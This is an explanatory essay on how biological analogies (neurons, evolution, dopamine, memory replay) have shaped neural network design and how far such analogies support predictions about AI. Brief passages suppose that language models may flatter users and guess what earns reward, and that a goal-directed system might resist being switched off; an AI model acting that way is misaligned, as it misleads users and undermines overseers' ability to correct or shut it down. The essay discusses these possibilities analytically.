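# Brains, evolution and the question of tool or agent: biological analogies in artificial intelligence

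## What the comparisons with biology claim

Researchers in artificial intelligence have used the language of biology since the field's first decades. Most of the field's recent progress has come from artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. Researchers compare these networks with brains and their training with evolution, and they disagree about whether the finished systems resemble living agents or ordinary tools. The disagreement matters because people who accept a comparison use it to predict how AI will behave and to decide how to build it or what the law should require of its developers.

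In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that research on the most advanced language models is "not about building animals. It is about summoning ghosts" (quoted by lnebres in *speaking with ghosts*). That month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he made this distinction because animals come from evolution, while language models come from imitating human writing. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told a TED audience in 2024 that people should think of AI as "a new kind of digital species" because the word "tools" does not capture what it can do, as Quartz reported. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, spoke in 2026 of non-biological things that are "other beings like us", in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on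 AI*.

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy says evolution gave animals drives for self-preservation, power, status and reproduction, and ready-made reactions such as fear and anger. He expects a language model to imitate the text it trained on, guess which behaviour will earn a reward, flatter the average user, and have much more uneven abilities than an animal. Hinton expects AI systems to be beings with a character, which could turn out well or badly. Glavcom's *Хрещений батько ШІ попередив про появу розумніших за людину істот* describes a talk in which he traced human cruelty and tribalism to natural selection and drew a parallel with the commercial race between AI companies. Karpathy writes of "commercial evolution". Both men infer a mind's character from the process that forms it, but they differ over how far the process that forms AI resembles the one that formed humans.

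### How an analogy supports a conclusion

An argument from analogy infers that a feature of a familiar thing also belongs to a less familiar one because the two are alike in other ways. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, gave an influential account of such arguments in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. Her simplest example, which Bartha (2015) retells in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, compares the Earth with the moon to consider whether humans live on the moon. Both bodies are spherical, which is a known likeness (Hesse's "positive analogy"). Only the Earth has an atmosphere, which is a known difference (the "negative analogy"). Humans live on the Earth, but the person making the comparison does not yet know whether they live on the moon (the "neutral analogy").

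Counting the similarities between two things does not show what to expect from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a deliberately absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with gathering in groups.

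Hesse therefore asked which features of the familiar thing help to cause which others. Her causal condition requires that the known likenesses be causally connected to the feature in question, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the less familiar case. The moon argument fails both requirements, because a round shape does not produce humans and the moon lacks the air that sustains them. A sounder example comes from pharmacology. In 1934 the researcher Schaumann noticed that meperidine, whose structure resembles morphine's, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. He conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects too, and tests on animals and eventually on humans showed it to be an effective painkiller. The shared structure gave him a reason for the conjecture, because chemical structure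 is the sort of thing that causes a drug's effects.

The same layout works for animals and language models.

| Animal | Language model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Many connected cells, whose connections change with experience | Many connected units, whose weights change in training | Known likeness |
| Descends from ancestors that survived and reproduced | Comes from training that reduced errors in predicting text | Known difference |
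| Tries to stay alive | ? | Feature in question |

Hesse's condition suggests testing each such comparison by identifying the mechanism that produced the result in biology and checking whether it is also present in AI. Animals try to stay alive because those that did so left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the tendency. Nothing in the training of a language model matches this closely. As Karpathy points out, a model that fails at a task does not die. The behavior of animals is therefore weak evidence that language models try to stay alive, though they might do so for other reasons. A model that imitates human writing may imitate the human wish to live, and a system with any long-term goal will usually get further toward it if nobody switches it off. A comparison that fails the test loses its value as evidence, so other evidence is needed to answer the question.

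Hesse's condition can be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as evidence against Hesse's condition. But Franklin's own conclusion was "Let the experiment be made", and when nobody knows the mechanism, it seems right to treat a long list of similarities as a reason to investigate.

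Whether a comparison holds also depends on how broadly the mechanism is described. Natural selection, in the narrow sense, works through birth, death and the copying of genes, none of which occur in the training of language models. Described more broadly, it is any process that keeps what scores well on some measure, which includes most AI training. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike, which allows for the broad description. Under Hesse's causal condition, however, a match at that level proves little if the result in biology depended on details that the broad description leaves out.

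### Neurons, units and training

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, often thousands of them, across junctions called synapses. Some signals make the cell more likely to fire and others less likely. When their combined effect passes a threshold, the cell fires, sending an electrical pulse along its fibre to further neurons. Experience can strengthen or weaken synapses, and neuroscientists widely regard these changes as a basis of memory.

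A unit in an artificial network is a greatly simplified version of a real neuron. It multiplies each numerical input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit using this function has two inputs, 1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8 and −0.4. The sum is 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the unit outputs 0.6. If the second input rises to 3, the sum falls to −0.4 and the output is 0. Without the nonlinear step, a network with many layers could compute nothing more than a single layer of weighted sums. The unit has no chemistry and fires no pulses, and Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, calls the analogy with real neurons "questionable".

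Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces a measured error. If the unit above should have produced 1 from its original inputs, its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Calculus gives the effect of each weight on that error. Here both weights should rise, the first by twice as much as the second because its input is twice as large. With a step size of 0.1, they become 0.88 and −0.36, the output becomes 0.70, and the error drops to 0.09. Training a large model repeats such steps many times over billions of weights.

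In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, the network learns to reduce its error in predicting the next piece of human text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Patel calculates that the version with 70 billion weights can store only about 0.07 bits per token. That is too little to hold all the text word for word, and Karpathy, in the same conversation, describes what the weights retain as "a hazy recollection".

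Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The system tries actions, and those that lead to more reward become more likely. It might receive a reward for answering a mathematics problem correctly or writing code that passes its tests. Developers generally use gradient descent here too, so reinforcement learning changes the same weights as pretraining, but in response to a different score.

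### Selection and learning in animals

Natural selection works on populations. Individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. Unlike gradient descent, this process never calculates which change would help. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and whole organisms then succeed or fail. The lasting product is a genome, which Patel puts at three gigabytes for humans (about three billion letters of DNA, at a byte each). That is far too little to specify every synapse, so a brain has to grow and then learn.

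Within-lifetime learning is what one animal or person learns between birth and death. How much of an ability comes from evolution and how much from this learning varies a great deal. Karpathy's example is the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how. Reading, by contrast, has to be learned, because writing was invented too recently for evolution to have built in the skill.

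People disagree about where pretraining belongs in this scheme. It resembles evolution because it comes first and produces a system that can learn a new pattern from a few examples. But it also resembles a lifetime of learning because it stores knowledge directly in the connections of a single network. Karpathy calls it "crappy evolution". Patel objects that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself, and Karpathy grants that he is right to push back.

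The contrast with animals is clearer after training ends. A released language model typically runs with fixed weights, and new information from a conversation stays in its temporary input, which Karpathy likens to working memory. Further training can erase earlier learning. Erden explains that when a network trains on a new task without examples of the old one, the error measures only its performance on the new task, so gradient descent can overwrite whatever the old task required. Humans and many other animals add new knowledge to what they already have. Erden's claim that current methods are "completely incapable" of this is overstated, because developers regularly train language models further without wiping out their general abilities. One way to reduce forgetting is to mix in older data, which Erden considers impractical for a machine that has to keep learning throughout its working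 life.

### Tools, agents and the uses of biology

A tool produces information or effects for a user and pursues no goal of its own. An agent chooses actions to bring about some outcome and changes them when circumstances change. A translation program is a tool, while a program that books a journey, and finds another route when the train is full, acts as an agent. Neither definition requires life or consciousness. AI companies often use "agent" to mean something more ambitious. Karpathy, for example, told Patel to think of an agent as "an employee or an intern". The same language model can be a tool or an agent, depending on the software around it and what people ask it to do.

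People turn to biology for three purposes, and the mechanism test matters more for some than for others. One purpose is to find a design. If an arrangement copied from the brain performs better than its rivals, it hardly matters to an engineer whether it works for the same reason. But a fruitful comparison can guide research for too long. In the nineteenth century, some physicists treated atoms like tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that they kept to this analogy for many years, and that quantum theory eventually gave an entirely different explanation.

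Forecasters use comparisons with biology to make predictions about AI, while speakers explaining AI to the public use them to describe it. The mechanism matters most for prediction, because the inference depends entirely on similar causes having similar effects. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* similarly distinguishes between analogies that teach, analogies that suggest a possible property, and analogies that support a belief in one.

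A loose description can be useful, but it easily turns into a prediction. Microsoft AI's *What is AI anyway?* presents Suleyman's "digital species" as a metaphor. In the talk, according to Quartz, he recommended the image as a way "to contain this wave". A species, unlike a spreadsheet, might spread beyond anyone's control. A listener who applies that warning to AI has accepted a claim about how AI behaves, which needs the same support as any other forecast.

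### Brains as computers

Many scientists and philosophers also make the reverse comparison, describing the brain as a computer. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) traces the philosophical version to Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that a mental state is defined by its role in a computation. Putnam thought the same kind of mental state could occur in different organisms, just as one program can run on different machines. On this view, a mind could in principle run on silicon.

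Some philosophers, and some researchers who start from biology, reject this. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the man gives sensible answers to written questions without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't make anything wet. He accepted that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Alexander Lerchner has recently renewed this criticism, using the term "abstraction fallacy" for treating a computational description as if it were the physical process itself. Bishop and Nasuto agree with him and add that consciousness depends on the way a living body organises and maintains itself through metabolism.

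Defenders of the computational view, such as Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski, reply that computation is a real property of certain physical mechanisms, including the brain's, and not just a way of describing them. Bishop and Nasuto answer that an observer still has to choose which physical states count as symbols and where the system ends.

This argument is mainly about consciousness and understanding. It does not settle whether a network can predict, plan or act as a brain does, since the man in Searle's room gives good answers. But it points to a weakness in comparisons between brains and AI. A scientist who describes the brain in terms of inputs, weights and outputs will find that it resembles an artificial network, because the description leaves out whatever the network lacks. The likeness counts as evidence only if it appears in something researchers can measure separately,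 such as recordings of brain activity or the errors that people and networks make on the same task.

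## The case for taking designs from brains and evolution

Engineers can judge a design borrowed from biology by building it and comparing it with the alternatives. For most of the history of AI, brains were the only examples of intelligence, and evolution was the only process that had produced one, so both were natural places to look for ideas. Some of the field's most useful methods came from them, though in each case the designers kept only a small part of the biology.

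### Neurons as logic gates

The artificial unit descends from a model that McCulloch and Pitts (1943) proposed in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. A neuron either fires or stays silent, so they used its state at each moment to represent a statement that is true or false. They assumed that a neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active together, and that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. They also assumed that the only significant delay occurs at the synapses and that the wiring never changes.

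Suppose neuron 3 needs two active excitatory synapses, and receives one from neuron 1 and one from neuron 2. Then

N₃(t) = N₁(t − 1) AND N₂(t − 1),

where N₃(t) means "neuron 3 fires at time t" and one unit of time is one synaptic delay. If both inputs fire at time 4, neuron 3 fires at time 5. If only one of them fires, the count is one and neuron 3 stays silent. With two synapses from each input, either input would be enough, and the neuron would act as an OR gate. An inhibitory synapse supplies "and not".

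McCulloch and Pitts proved that such gates can be combined to match any logical expression that meets certain conditions. One of their examples reproduces an illusion in which a cold object held briefly to the skin feels hot. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the cold receptor is active at one moment and silent at the next, while the "cold" neuron fires if the receptor is active for two moments in a row.

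McCulloch and Pitts knew that they had simplified real neurons, whose thresholds shift with recent activity and whose connections change with learning. They argued that a fixed, fictitious net could reproduce the behaviour of a changing one, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Later networks kept their basic unit, which combines its inputs and compares the result with a threshold.

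In *AI Is Evolving*, the Google executives Agüera y Arcas and Manyika also credit neuroscience with the logic gates inside ordinary computers, which they say engineers first conceived as artificial neurons. That gives biology a little too much credit, because Claude Shannon had shown in 1937 how to do logic with electrical relays, without reference to neurons. But John von Neumann did draw on McCulloch and Pitts in his 1945 design for a computer that stores its own program.

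### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, thought these logical models could never account for a real brain. They needed exact wiring, but the wiring of brains differs from one animal to the next and, he believed, is largely random at birth. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) drew instead on the psychologist Donald Hebb and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had also written about the mind. He took from them the view that a brain stores what it learns as changes in its connections and keeps no picture of the original stimulus. Hebb had proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other.

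The perceptron has a "retina" of sensory points, which connect at random to a layer of association units. Each association unit adds up its excitatory and inhibitory inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. These units drive a set of response units, which suppress each other so that only one stays active. In the 1958 version, active association units gain "value", which strengthens their later signals. In one variant, they gain it at the expense of inactive units, as if cells were competing for nutrients.

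Rosenblatt soon adopted a rule that depends on mistakes. If the machine classifies an example correctly, nothing changes. If it makes a mistake, each weight changes as follows:

new weight = old weight + step size × correct answer × input,

where the correct answer is +1 or −1. Take two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights of 0.2 and −0.6, and let the correct answer be +1. The weighted sum is −0.4, so the machine wrongly answers −1. With a step size of 0.5 the weights become 0.7 and −0.1, the sum becomes 0.6, and the answer is now right. Novikoff, in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof that this procedure stops making mistakes after a finite number of corrections, provided that some set of weights classifies every example correctly.

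Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I Perceptron. Lehigh University's *Principles of Neurodynamics*, a library exhibit on his 1962 book, describes the machine as effective at classifying images after training, though newspapers promised far more. Its single layer of adjustable weights could divide examples only by a flat boundary, so it could not learn a rule as simple as "one or the other, but not both". Networks with several trained layers can learn such a rule, but training them took a method from calculus that owed little to the brain.

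Modern networks no longer use the competition for nutrients or the layer of fixed random connections, but they have kept Rosenblatt's main departure from McCulloch and Pitts, which was to let experience set the connections of a large network instead of having its designer specify each one.

### From the cat's visual cortex to image recognition

In 1958 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that the cells did not respond to the light and dark spots they were shown. After several hours on one cell, the two men inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it into the instrument, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the slide had cast a faint moving line, and the cell was responding to lines at that angle, not to the dot.

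Hubel and Wiesel then distinguished two types of cell. A simple cell responds to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* explains that it sums light roughly linearly over regions that excite it and regions that inhibit it. A complex cell also prefers a particular angle but responds to an edge anywhere within a larger area. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that each simple cell collects signals from earlier cells whose fields lie along a line. They suggested that a complex cell collects signals from simple cells that share an angle but differ in position.

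In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this scheme into a network called the neocognitron. He alternated layers of "S-cells", which detect a feature at one place, with layers of "C-cells", which respond if any of several neighbouring S-cells does. He gave all the S-cells for one feature the same weights, so that the network could detect that feature anywhere in the image.

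Suppose the detector works on a single row of pixels and subtracts each pixel from the one on its right. On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 it gives 0, 1, 0, 0, with the 1 marking the edge. If the edge moves one place to the right, the row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the detector gives 0, 0, 1, 0. A C-cell that takes the largest of the four values outputs 1 both times, so its output shows that there is an edge but not exactly where it is.

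A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across an image, an operation called convolution. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one by gradient descent to read handwritten postcodes. In 2012 a much larger one, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet contest in recognising photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. That result persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks.

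These networks leave out much of the cat's visual system. Cortex has many connections running from later areas back to earlier ones, which the standard designs lack. It also has no known way of copying synaptic strengths from one patch to another, so a brain has to grow or learn separately in each place what engineers get by sharing weights. The networks do keep a hierarchy in which local detectors alternate with steps that tolerate small shifts. This works for cats and computers alike because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. An engineer could have started from that fact alone, but this is the clearest case of borrowing from the brain because Fukushima started from Hubel and Wiesel's work and named his cells after theirs.

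### Prediction errors and dopamine

Temporal-difference learning came from research on how animals behave. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal that regularly came before food. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin showed that such learning takes more than pairing two events, contrary to what psychologists had assumed for decades. He taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then presented a light together with the noise before the shock. The rats learned little about the light, apparently because they could already predict the shock from the noise. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn in proportion to their surprise, the difference between the outcome they get and the outcome they expected.

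Their model treated each trial as a single event, so it could not represent the order of events within a trial. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who later wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay against building human ideas about thinking into AI, extended it to continuous time in the 1980s. Their learner compares each prediction with the next one, without waiting for the final outcome:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

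Here V is the total reward the learner expects from a given situation onwards, r is any reward that arrives during the step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner adds a fraction of the prediction error, δ, to V(now).

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 always follows. Suppose also that γ is 1, the fraction is 0.5, and the learner begins with no expectations. On the first trial, the juice is unexpected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the learner partly expects juice once the light comes on, so the light produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the error when the juice arrives falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

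| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had meanwhile been recording from monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that these neurons behave like δ. They fired in response to unexpected juice. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice did not arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

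This is the best evidence that an idea in AI and a process in the brain share a mechanism. Sutton and Barto had worked from behaviour, not these recordings, so the match was a real test of the theory. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) later tested cause and effect by repeating Kamin's design with rats and a sugary reward, and artificially activating dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added signal, which they would normally have ignored.

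Dopamine neurons also respond to movement and novelty, and some neuroscientists prefer a different theory. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) argued from experiments on mice that dopamine helps animals work backwards from a reward to its likely causes. But the formula has led to discoveries in the brain. AI researchers had found that programs learn better if they predict a range of possible rewards instead of just the average. Will Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how optimistic their predictions are, as this method would require.

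Temporal-difference learning uses the error in predicting reward but leaves out the rest of the brain's reward system, including hunger, thirst and the chemistry of dopamine. Engineers used it in the 1990s to train a backgammon program to near world-champion level. Some reinforcement learning methods for language models still use it, while others don't predict future reward.

### Replaying memories

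The hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming new memories, contains cells that fire when an animal is at a particular place. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported in 1994 that cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Later recordings showed the cells replaying whole routes at high speed, sometimes in reverse. According to a leading theory, this replay gradually trains the rest of the brain on a mix of old and new experiences, which protects earlier knowledge from being overwritten.

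DeepMind's 2015 network for Atari video games had a similar mechanism. It stored its last million or so moments of play and trained on small random samples of them. Consecutive moments in a game closely resemble each other, and a network that learns from them in order tends to adjust too much to the most recent ones. On Breakout, the network scored about 317 with this replay and about 10 without it.

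The DeepMind team called the method biologically inspired, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's paper, mainly to get more use out of each experience. Neuroscience gave DeepMind a reason to take the technique seriously but seems not to have been its source. The hippocampus also replays experiences in ordered, compressed sequences, while DeepMind's network drew moments at random because that made training stable.

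### Evolution as a way of designing programs

Alan Turing suggested borrowing from evolution in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed building a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He expected that finding a good "child machine" would take trial and error, and he compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped this would be quicker than evolution, partly because the experimenter was "not restricted to random mutations". An experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change that would fix it.

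John Holland's genetic algorithms, which he set out in a 1975 book, stay much closer to biology. The computer holds a population of candidate solutions, each written as a string of symbols, and gives each a score called its fitness. Those with higher scores produce more offspring. Two parents exchange sections of their strings, and occasional random changes serve as mutation. If fitness is the number of 1s in a string, the parents 11110000 and 00011111 score 4 and 5. When they swap their second halves, one child is 11111111, which scores 8, and the other is 00010000, which scores 1 and probably leaves no descendants.

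Holland kept variation, inheritance and selection. He dropped the growth of a body from an embryo, and replaced the struggle to survive in a changing environment with a score chosen by the programmer. The method is useful where an engineer can measure how good a design is but does not know how to derive a good one. In 2006 NASA launched small satellites carrying an antenna that an evolutionary program had designed, with a bent-wire shape that few engineers would have drawn. But most random changes to a computer program break it, which long limited what this method could do with software.

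Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve deals with this problem by having language models write the mutations (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. The system puts some of the better programs found so far in a prompt, and a language model proposes changes. The system then runs and scores the new programs and adds the good ones to its collection. It uses older techniques from evolutionary computing to avoid filling the collection with near-copies of one early success (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). It can keep separate populations, like animals on different islands, or save the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

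*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the changes in AlphaEvolve as "not random character flips", which distinguishes them from mutations in an organism. The language model that makes them has been trained on a great deal of human code and is given the parent programs and any advice from the user, so its changes usually follow the rules of the programming language and have some purpose. Its role is much the same as that of Turing's experimenter, who thinks of a change likely to fix a weakness. Selection remains as strict as in Holland's method, because a plausible change that scores badly is discarded.

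Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. The company also reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when the standard 1969 method is applied twice. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. They found that it worked best on problems where small improvements lead steadily towards a good solution, and was less reliable on others. They also found that runs using only the most capable model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later uses in chip design,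 DNA sequencing and delivery routing.

It is harder to say how much of this success is due to evolution. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four similar, openly available systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). The systems most often adjusted a numerical constant, although changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

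The family trees were also short. Each run made 100 attempts, but the median winning program on the mathematical tasks was six steps from the original. When the researchers took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned their constants by a standard statistical method, 13 equalled or beat the best program of the whole run. Natural evolution builds complex organs by accumulating small changes over many generations, and little of that happened here. In these open systems, much of the gain seems to come from what the language model had already learned and from ordinary tuning. AlphaEvolve might do better, but Google has not published comparable records of its runs.

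### Borrowed ideas and later likenesses

Artificial networks can resemble brains in ways their designers did not copy, though people who argue for learning from biology sometimes count every resemblance as borrowed. The first layer of the 2012 ImageNet network contained detectors for edges at various angles, much like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had borrowed the network's layout, but training produced the detectors. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already shown in 1996 that a program that learns to describe natural photographs efficiently develops similar ones. The likeness therefore reflects the images that both the network and the brain process, and it would probably appear in many learning systems not based on biology.

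Attention, the central operation of today's language models, is a more disputed case. It lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it to machine translation in 2014 because earlier networks had to compress a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and so translated long sentences poorly. The name comes from psychology, and other researchers at the time were building networks that moved a narrow gaze across an image as the eye does. But the calculation was a solution to an engineering problem, and nobody had derived it from measurements of a brain. James Whittington and colleagues found a close mathematical relation between a modified version of attention-based models and a theory of the hippocampus, but only after the design already existed.

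A likeness to the brain can be useful even when it is noticed only after a method has been built. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and three colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that neuroscience can both suggest new methods and support existing ones, because a method also found in the brain is more likely to be part of a complete intelligent system. An engineer whose program is failing then has some reason to keep working on it. The dopamine findings are the best example of this kind of support. The argument is weaker when the two share only a broad description, such as "giving weight to what matters", which fits almost any competent system.

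### The NeuroAI programme

Hassabis and his colleagues wanted to copy the brain's methods and ignore its physical details. One of their examples was a method for reducing forgetting in neural networks, which DeepMind had published the same year. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the synapses that strengthen then become resistant to change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues imitated this in a network. After it learned one task, they estimated how much each weight mattered to its performance, then penalised changes to the important weights while it learned the next. The network could learn several Atari games in turn and keep much of its skill at the earlier ones, though it did not match separate networks trained on one game each.

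In 2023, Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including Bengio and LeCun, argued in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while language appeared only very recently. In their view, most of the difficulty of intelligence lies in skills that humans share with other animals. They proposed a broader goal, an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial animal has to match a real one. An artificial beaver, for instance, might have to build a dam. Such a machine would need to cope with unfamiliar surroundings and use little energy, like the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

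Language models have since advanced enormously without following this route, and recent proposals concentrate on what they still do badly. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) concede that neuroscience and AI have been "only loosely inter-connected" during the past few years of progress. A longer 2026 roadmap with the same main title came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025. It identifies three weaknesses of current AI: it handles the physical world poorly, it learns in ways that produce brittle systems, and it uses a lot of energy and data. To improve how AI handles the physical world, the roadmap recommends designing a robot's body and its controller together, as evolution did with animals. To make systems less brittle, it suggests learning at several speeds at once, with chemical-like signals that control when and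 how much the system learns. To reduce energy use, it proposes chips that compute only when a signal arrives, noting that most neurons are silent most of the time.

The case is probably strongest for hardware. Ordinary chips spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor, whereas a brain stores its memories in the same connections that do the processing. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika expect that within a few years there will be chips with millions of small processors per square centimetre, all working at once on numbers stored beside them. The survey *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) treats brain-like hardware as part of the route to more general AI. These are still forecasts, and the chips that train today's leading models are not built this way.

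Other researchers think the programme is too narrow because it looks only at neurons. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, point out that living things solved problems long before nervous systems evolved. When experimenters grow an eye on a tadpole's tail, connected to the spinal cord rather than the brain, the animal can still learn from what the eye detects, even though no ancestor ever faced that situation. An artificial network whose camera was suddenly rewired would normally need retraining, and Pezzulo and Levin want machines whose parts can reorganise themselves as the tadpole's do. They offer principles but no working system, and they disclose that a company hoping to commercialise bio-inspired AI funds Levin's laboratory.

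The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, published in 2025 by the start-up Sapient Intelligence, has a slow module for planning and a fast one for detail, modelled on the way different regions of the brain work at different speeds. With only 27 million weights, it did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In an independent test, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, replaced the two modules with a standard network of similar size and found that the scores hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from having the model revise its answer repeatedly, which the Sapient team had said much less about.

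## The case for building AI without copying biology

Many AI researchers would conclude from ARC Prize's test of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model that progress comes mainly from faster computers, more data and better engineering, and that a design's resemblance to the brain has little to do with how well it works.

Convolutional networks are a good example for those who argue against copying biology, even though the networks' layout came from the cat's visual cortex. The network that LeCun's team trained in 1989 had fewer than 10,000 separate weights and learned from about 7,300 images of digits. The 2012 ImageNet winner had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs, using graphics chips designed for video games. Both networks borrowed about as much from biology, so the gap in ability between them came from computing power, data and engineering improvements.

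Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of scale on language models in 2020. They found that

L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is the error in predicting text and C is the amount of computing used in training, provided that the network and its data grow to match. Ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The proportions of the network, such as its depth and width, mattered far less.

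### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that methods which improve with more computing eventually beat those that rely on researchers' knowledge of the problem, because computing keeps getting cheaper. He names two methods that seem to improve without limit: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second. Many researchers had spent years programming an understanding of chess into computers, and some of them complained that people do not play this way. Go followed a similar course about 20 years later. Early Go programs used human knowledge to avoid searching, but later, more successful programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without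 any human games, won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from recordings outperformed 1970s programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first programmed their systems to look for edges, cylinders or other hand-chosen features. Modern networks learn their own features, and Sutton says the only things still built in are convolution and a few assumptions about which changes to an image do not matter.

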